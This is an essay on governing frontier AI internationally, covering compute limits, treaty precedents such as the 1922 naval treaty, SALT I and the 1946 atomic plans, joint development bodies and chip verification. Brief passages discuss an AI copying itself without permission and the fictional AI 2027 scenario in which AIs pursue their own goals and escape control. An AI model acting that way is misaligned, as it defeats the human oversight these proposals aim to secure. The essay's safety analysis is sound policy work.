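*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, with outside auditors checking the allocation. The auditors wouldn't have to judge each experiment, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share. Few companies would publish their best ideas for making models more powerful, so they would be less likely to count that work as safety research. Publication would also let the other country benefit from the work, which matters more for a treaty than for a national law.

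A ban on research "without human involvement" would become less effective as AI systems do more of the work. An engineer who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments a day is involved but has little control over the research. The rule would have to state what the engineer must understand about an experiment before approving it.

### Washington, 1922: counting tons

Naval negotiators faced a similar choice of unit a century ago. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including unfinished ones. The following February, five powers signed a treaty that allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Negotiators also had to define a ship's tonnage, which included its crew, guns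 and ammunition but excluded fuel so that navies with oceans to cross would not be at a disadvantage.

Limiting tonnage worked fairly well for battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The powers almost stopped building them for a decade. But for cruisers the treaty limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and its guns, to 8 inches, not the number of ships. Navies soon competed to build cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals, and the United States, Britain and Japan capped their cruiser fleets only in 1930.

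Japan had asked for 70 percent of American naval strength and got 60. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates the lowest ratio they could accept. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer in its own waters. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

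### SALT I, 1972: counting launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. Launchers were the silos for land-based missiles and the tubes on submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and Washington accepted the smaller number partly because it had more bombers and was already fitting its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets.

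The number of launchers held steady while the number of warheads grew. By 1975 the United States had 550 launchers for Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads too, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. The United States had left multiple warheads out of the earlier limits because it led in them, and the omission then helped the Soviet Union. The two countries limited warheads directly in their 1991 treaty, which assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile.

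SALT I shows how leaving a term undefined can weaken a limit. The agreement barred either side from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then replaced some of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19.

Pretraining compute is like missile launchers, because it takes large buildings that outsiders can find. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods are more like warheads, which are harder for them to see. A country that leads in methods might push for a limit on compute alone, as the United States did with launchers, and regret it once its rival has learned the methods. The rival could catch up sooner than the Soviet Union did with missiles, because AI researchers publish their work and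 change jobs.

### Red lines

A red line doesn't have to be defined by a number. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. It asks them to build on existing frameworks and company promises so that all advanced developers are accountable to the same thresholds. With less than four weeks left before the deadline, the closest result is the American and Chinese pledges on military AI, which don't limit development.

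An explainer on the OECD's website distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. A ban on using AI to impersonate people is a red line on use, since it restricts the user even if the system is capable of impersonation. A red line on behavior requires developers to design the system so that it never does the forbidden thing.

Red lines for AI behavior can restrict development much more than they seem to. For example, a rule might forbid any AI from copying itself without permission. If the rule penalizes developers only after an AI copies itself, they can still build any model they like. If it requires them to prove beforehand that a model won't do so, it would in effect halt development of any model capable of copying itself, because no developer can yet guarantee how an advanced model will act. Governments could sign the same red line but interpret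 it differently, so the text should state who has to prove what, and when.

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said the world lacks the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who opposes a slowdown today could still sign.

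In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He called current models a "gold mine" for such research, so an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

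His November essay turns parts of this into five principles for American law: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and safety standards that rise with capability. Companies would assess a model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and authorities could stop either activity, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

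The wait may delay superintelligence less than it appears to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing in proportion, delaying superintelligence by a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, since the two results suggest that each extra day of waiting adds slightly less delay. These results come from one model of a process nobody has observed. The wait also gives people time to examine a new AI model before its successor arrives, which is useful even if superintelligence comes only slightly later.

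In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that domestic pacing can't make the risk very small. He expects safety to need many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

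Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. But his own company, Anthropic, shows how weak voluntary pacing can be. METR found that it was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei concedes that only law can ensure that every company complies. The same reasoning applies to states, which would need a treaty instead of a law.

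### A halt and the MIRI draft

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported building it and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and keep it under control. It had over 50,000 signatories within weeks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement gives no threshold or definition, which made it easy for people who disagree about much else to sign.

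Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. These are its main duties:

| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Medium training runs | Approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, using only approved methods |
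| Small training runs | Nothing below 10²² FLOP |
| Existing chips | States find them and bring them under monitoring |
| New chips | States track them from the factory |
| Groups of chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities |
| Research | A ban on work toward more capable general AI, and on work that would defeat the monitoring |
| Countries outside the treaty | Export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them |
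| Decisions | An executive council that begins with the United States and China and can add members |

The treaty would limit new training to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below today's frontier and below what was used for some models that anyone can already download. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the H100 calculation above, reaching the limit takes about 290 chips running for 100 days, and those chips would cost about $9 million at the prices Scher and colleagues give. Existing models could stay in use. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because methods will probably have improved before the treaty enters into force.

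Sixteen H100s do about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so an unmonitored group would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. But if methods kept improving so that the same result took a third as much compute each year, after three years those 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ model in 67 days. After nine years, a home computer with a chip a tenth as fast as an H100 could do it in about two weeks. This is why the draft includes its most controversial duty, the ban on research. Without it, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

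Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban can be narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. They would exempt specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but the boundary would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train any model. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for the full treaty and propose reaching it in stages.

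### Lost benefits and stockpiled progress

A halt would delay medical advances. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay will kill people. Suppose a year's delay led to 10 million deaths, an invented figure. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million lives, so the delay would save more people than it killed if it lowered the risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point. That is a small reduction if the risk is near 10 percent, the example Scher and colleagues use. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible would count only the deaths from the delay. The draft's exemption for specialized AI would prevent some of these deaths, but not those from diseases that only a more capable general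 system could cure.

Progress could also build up during a halt and take effect all at once when it ends. If training stopped for three years while methods improved threefold a year and the stock of chips doubled every year, the first training run afterward could effectively be 216 times as large as the last one before the halt. Anthropic's postponement shows the same problem on a small scale. UA.News notes that the company's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time. A research ban would reduce the backlog, but ideas are much harder to monitor than chips. It's probably safer to plan for some backlog and end a halt gradually.

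### A freeze that favors the leader

Beijing and Washington could each complain that a limit helps the other side. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a Global Times commentary described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

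Each complaint is partly right. If existing models stay in use, American companies keep the better products, possibly for decades. But the United States also gives up the chance to turn its lead into a decisive advantage, the outcome China has most reason to fear. Amodei's version is harder for Beijing to accept because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, it combines pacing with tighter chip controls and measures to stop China from copying American models.

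In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals and received a promise about Pacific fortifications in return. An AI agreement could compensate the weaker side in a similar way, perhaps with access to existing American models. A ratio would be a poor model for AI, though, because while a navy with three-fifths of its rival's battleships is weaker, a superintelligence trained with three-fifths of the compute could still escape control. The limit has to be the same for every state, even if it affects some more than others.

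### Agreeing when to lift the limit

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt, including a safety field with years of proven results, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a development project under global monitoring. These aims are reasonable, but an official could not apply them as tests. "Consensus" does not specify whose scientists must agree, and the 2025 statement has the same problem.

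Estimates of the time required differ just as widely. Amodei hopes for a year or two, Lifland expects many years, and Scher and colleagues would plan for it to take decades. Some researchers think AI could do the safety research quickly, which would shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the safety problem, while a stronger one would pose the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

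Who can lift the limit matters as much as the condition for lifting it. If both governments have to agree, either can keep the limit in place forever. If either can end it alone, the limit lasts only until one of them decides to do so. SALT I avoided this question with a five-year term, but compliance becomes less attractive near the end of a fixed term, as it usually does with interim deals.

Governments could instead raise the limit in steps. They might raise the training threshold tenfold only after outside testers had studied models at the current level for two years without a serious loss of control. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would then take at least four years. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, but they could do so while the models were relatively weak and before either side knew whose model would fail.

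## Placing development under a joint international body

Common ownership goes further than limits on AI development because it gives the most dangerous work to one international organization and forbids everyone else from doing it. Governments have seriously negotiated over such an arrangement once before, for atomic energy in 1946.

### Why the 1946 consultants distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Seven weeks later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal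 report, rejected the most popular idea of the time, to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban.

Their main reason was that producing nuclear power and building a bomb involve mostly the same steps. If countries could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge how each country intended to use the product. Neighbors would suspect the worst, which would give them a reason to start secret programs. Inspection also had severe practical problems. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. Talented people wouldn't want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognize a new kind of factory.

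The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own and operate everything they classed as dangerous: uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under license, including medical research and some power generation.

This made violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine breaks the rules, and inspectors don't have to prove what its owner plans to do with the ore.

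The licensed power stations were to run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that effective denaturing was speculative even then and has never worked as hoped. Without it, many of the power stations classed as safe should have been classed as dangerous.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

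President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made large changes to the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns them | The Authority manages them, but private companies do the mining and refining | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
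| Punishment | Not settled | "Immediate, swift, and sure," with no veto | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| First step | A survey and control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage | Given up once no other state can build one | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The consultants had deliberately avoided addressing enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch made both central to his plan, under which a permanent member of the Security Council could not veto punishment for its own atomic violation. That punishment could include an atomic attack. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto.

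At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote effectively ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

### Testing the explanations

One explanation is that each plan asked the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch's survey would have shown Washington where Soviet uranium was while American factories kept making bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets could bargain only with the secrecy of their research and their uranium, and that the United States wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have first disarmed the only country that had bombs, with little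 assurance that nobody else was building them.

A fairer sequence of steps would have removed one obstacle to agreement, but neither government was trying very hard to find such a sequence. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Historians think Moscow did not expect its own proposal to succeed either.

A second explanation for the failure to agree on international control is the American monopoly on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials expected to stay ahead for years, so they saw little reason to trade the bomb away. (The stockpile was smaller than American planners knew. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven.) Some scholars consider the monopoly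 the main explanation. The historian Shane Maddock sees Baruch's plan as a deliberate propaganda ploy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. But no agreement followed when the monopoly ended in 1949. This is an imperfect test of the explanation, because the two sides trusted each other even less by then.

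Soviet secrecy was also an obstacle. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers, and several American generals favored striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The Soviet Union did accept American inspectors in 1987, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then it had thousands of warheads and a very different leader, so its earlier secrecy may have come as much from weakness as from principle.

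The last explanation is that Stalin had decided to build a bomb whatever the UN did. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Papers from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the Soviet negotiating position closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

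Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin's decision seems the strongest of them, because it would have defeated even a perfectly sequenced plan. But he sped up his program after Hiroshima, so his decision was partly a response to the American bomb. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is true but too general to help much, since ten governments voted for the plan, though most of them had no atomic program to surrender.

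An AI agreement made before anyone has superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, although the United States would still have a lead.

### Where the atomic comparison holds and where it fails

AI, like atomic energy, has peaceful and dangerous uses that are hard to separate. In both cases, countries fear coming second, and the trailing country suspects that international control is a way to keep it behind. The consultants' best idea also applies quite well to AI. If only a joint body may train models above a certain size, any other large training run is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the model is for.

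AI and nuclear energy depend on very different materials. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy requires well-defined techniques and materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Barnard and colleagues knew how much their plan relied on this, and wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips that a given model needs. AI is also software, so a thief can copy a model without leaving the gap in a stockpile that stolen uranium would.

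Ownership is another difference. In 1946 Washington could offer the UN its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford because it owned them. Today it would have to buy out or compel private companies, whose shareholders and staff would have a say. China's government would also have to take over private firms such as DeepSeek.

There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to convince the public. Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI's accident risks as subtler and more dependent on theory. They add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A state might therefore be less content with an equal share.

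### The AI proposals

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, to inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or compute. They also raised the possibility of a joint government project that existing developers could join. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, but at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he again suggested that the world may need something like the IAEA.

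An agency of this kind inspects dangerous work that others own, which is close to the arrangement the 1946 consultants thought insufficient. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that it might also move too slowly for AI and fall under the influence of the industry it oversees. The agency also could not cut off a violator's supply of chips by itself, because states, not the IAEA, apply export controls.

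The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is much closer to the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that it be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere, but work on narrow AI could continue. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and a global cap on compute. The cap would let MAGIC's researchers study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible, although the 1946 plan failed because it was politically infeasible.

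A "CERN for AI" is named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote. People use the phrase for very different proposals. In February 2025 the European Commission applied it to a plan for large data centers that European companies and researchers could share, which has little to do with controlling superintelligence. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, which suits particle physics, but publishing a dangerous model would make it available to everyone. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN that kept its models secret would be more like MAGIC.

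Other plans start with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States, to carry out the largest training runs. Under the proposal, countries without approved AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, suggested in 2025 that an American-led project could borrow from Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964. Intelsat weighted votes by investment. The United States began with about 61 percent of the vote, which let it block major decisions, but to pass them it needed the support of members with at least another 12.5 percent.

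Beijing would probably see an allied project as simply the American side of the race. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed an equal US-China project, so the last row of the table describes only the features one would need.

| Model | Who holds the chips and weights | Who decides to train | How benefits are shared | Development outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency | Companies | Companies, within the agency's limits | Left to companies and governments | Allowed, with inspection |
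| MAGIC | The consortium | World leaders and AI experts, once they judge it safe | Equitably among signatories | Banned for advanced general AI |
| CERN model | The organization | A council with one vote per member | Through published results | Allowed |
| Allied partnership | Member governments and companies | The members, led by the United States | Mainly through access to chips | Restricted through the chip supply |
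| Equal US-China project | Both states jointly | Both have to agree | By treaty | Banned, or the race continues |

### Dividing the benefits

Sharing revenue "equitably" could mean several different divisions. If a joint body earned $100 billion a year and divided it equally among the 193 members of the UN, each would get about $518 million, or roughly $50,000 per person in Tuvalu and 36 cents per person in India. Dividing it by population would give everyone about $12. Dividing it by contribution would return most of it to the United States and China, which would make joining more attractive to them and less attractive to everyone else.

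Access may also matter more than money. The 1946 plan would have let countries lease fuel and run their own research reactors. A joint AI body could similarly let members use older, well-tested models on its computers for medicine or science while keeping the newest ones closed. The charter should state when the body may cut off a member's access.

### Who controls the shared system

If a joint body trains a system far more capable than anything its members have, the computers will still be in some country, and that country's army could seize them.

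Barnard and colleagues faced the same problem and did not expect a UN guard to stop an army. They proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. They also estimated that a country diverting fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs, which would give other countries time to respond.

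Spreading copies of an AI model gives much weaker protection, because a state that seizes a trained model can use it the same day. The other states would need their own copies and enough chips to match the seizing state's. Each extra site also adds to the risk of theft. If each of five sites has an independent 2 percent risk of theft per year, the risk that at least one loses a copy in a given year is nearly 10 percent.

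The body could encrypt a stored copy of the model's weights and divide the key among five members so that any three can unlock the weights but any two learn nothing about the key. In the simplest version of this method, any two members can recover the key together. The key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. Two members can draw the line from their points, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. More complex curves work the same way when more members are required.

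The key protects the model only until someone runs it, because the chips then have to work with the decrypted weights, and the host controls the chips. Some processors keep data encrypted even during use, but researchers have repeatedly defeated such protections when they had physical access to the hardware.

The members could also split the running model, with the first half of its layers in the United States and the second half in China, so that neither half would work alone. Signals take about 0.11 seconds to travel 11,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, so each conversation could produce at most nine words or word fragments per second, which is slow but usable. However, each host would see its own half at work and could try to train a replacement for the other, probably at a much lower cost than starting from scratch.

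A member state's engineers could secretly train the system to favor their government, which might make seizing it unnecessary. Nobody has a reliable test for this. The best available precaution is probably to record all the training data and code and let each major member check them independently. Staff also take what they know back to their home countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Toby Ord's argument that even security like that of Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, would not stop key ideas from leaking.

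The members also have to decide who may give the system orders. Wallace thought the 1946 argument over the veto was meaningless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war anyway. The veto matters more in a body that controls a superintelligence, because a majority could use the system against the minority. A sensible charter would require both the United States and China to agree before the body trains or runs its newest system, and would let either shut it down. Either could then delay a medical breakthrough during a dispute over Taiwan, which is another reason to provide everyday benefits through older models under looser rules.

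None of these arrangements helps if the system doesn't obey anyone. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor that is supposed to serve both countries. In one of the two endings it serves neither, because the AIs that designed it were already pursuing their own goals. Joint ownership removes the pressure to race, which gives researchers more time, but they still have to work out how to control what they build. The body should therefore begin with research on weaker models and train stronger ones only if its members separately decide to allow it.

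Protection against seizure would still rest mainly on what the other members could do afterward. One of the 1946 consultants' criteria was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. For AI, this means no member should host so many of the joint body's chips that seizing them would put it too far ahead for the others to catch up.

### A smaller joint project

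The United States and China could start by jointly developing verification technology, which neither would want to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that countries cooperate on this technology because all of them gain if everyone uses the same trusted tools. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, so that each side could check the other's compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting their size, which both countries ratified in 1990. A US-China laboratory could do similar work on devices that monitor AI chips, without either country handing over an AI model.

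## Verifying compliance

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Inspectors have to show both that no party has a large undeclared computing site and that no forbidden work takes place at the declared ones. A monitoring device that both sides trust would not be enough, because someone has to find the chips before anyone can monitor them. Governments can already do a fair amount of the first task, at least for big sites, but for the second they mostly have designs, pilots and laboratory tests.

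### How much detection is enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the second task down further. At a declared site, a government has to show that its account of the work is true, that this work is allowed, and that the same chips did nothing else. A government could cheat on any of these three points or use a hidden site, and it will choose the option least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of forbidden work at declared sites but find only 30 percent of hidden sites, a cheating government would use a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of detection. That would be too low in the hypothetical race between two states, where deterring cheating required a chance of timely detection above about 48 percent.

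Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If three methods each have an independent 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. In practice the methods are rarely independent, since a government that hides a site from satellites will probably also vet the people who work there.

Inspectors also have to detect violations in time. If they visit a site on one random day a year, the chance that they arrive during a 100-day training run is 27 percent. To do better, they need continuous monitoring or records that remain after the run ends.

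### From three parts to six layers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early verification design with three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips. The system excludes consumer devices.

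Saved snapshots let inspectors check a sample of chips. If 1,000 of a site's 29,000 chips did forbidden work, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements because a careful cheater can evade them. They expect that cheaters could also evade the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

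The table gives rough ratings for the main methods, including whether each would find an undeclared site with 1,070 chips.

| Method | What it can show | Cost to secrecy | Readiness in late 2026 | Finds the small hidden site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts | Who received each chip | Low | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones | Yes, if its chips were recorded |
| Satellites and power records | Where large sites are | Low | In use | Probably not |
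| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Low to moderate | Early | Only if its chips take part |
| Inspectors | Whether a site matches its declaration | High without limits on access | Usable now | Only with a tip |
| Sealed monitors | What kind of work chips do, and how much | Moderate | Laboratory tests and designs | No |
| Computing records | Which program and data a chip used | Low if the security holds | Pilots | No |
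| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Moderate | Usable now | Possibly |
| Intelligence | Whatever agencies can find out | Outside the parties' control | In use | Possibly |

### Large sites, small sites and satellites

In the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, a developer needed 29,000 H100 chips, which draw about 40 megawatts (MW) at about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling. If efficiency tripled each year, 1,070 chips would be enough after three years, and they would draw about 1.5 MW.

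Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out what outsiders could notice about computing sites of different sizes. A site above 10 MW needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building, and the chips need little room. A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket.

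Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Satellite monitoring would therefore probably find a 40 MW site and miss a 1.5 MW one. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that if a government tries to hide data centers, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

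Electricity records have much the same limit. Data centers draw nearly constant power, unlike most offices and shops. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, only about 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, so investigators could look into each of them. At a threshold of 1 MW, there could be up to 30,000. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

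The power needed for the forbidden project would fall below 10 MW after about 15 months at the threefold rate, or after about nine months at a sixfold rate.

Satellites worked better for the SALT agreements of 1972, because missile silos stayed large enough to see from orbit. The agreements also made monitoring easier by barring each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" (its satellites and other remote sensors) or deliberately hiding weapons from them. A joint commission handled complaints in private. When Soviet officials objected to shelters that American crews had put over some silos during construction, the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

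In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The satellite images didn't settle the argument over the radar's purpose, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989.

An AI agreement could copy the ban on concealment. Burying a data center or disguising its cooling equipment would then be a violation, whatever the chips inside were used for.

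### Counting and locating chips

Chip accounts can expose small sites as well as large ones because they follow each chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. Few companies would have to take part, since TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think production is concentrated enough to track new chips for the next few years, and that governments could halt production at any factory they can't monitor.

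Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the sites of only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the missing owners, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 34 of the large sites, or more than 900 of the small ones.

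Response times can also help verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fiber take about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of the server. A delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has copied its key. This check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in. If someone has disconnected a chip, it won't reply, but inspectors will at least know which chip to ask about.

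Simpler methods are more developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centers as relatively established, including live tours in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. It rates audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies rent out as novel. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt.

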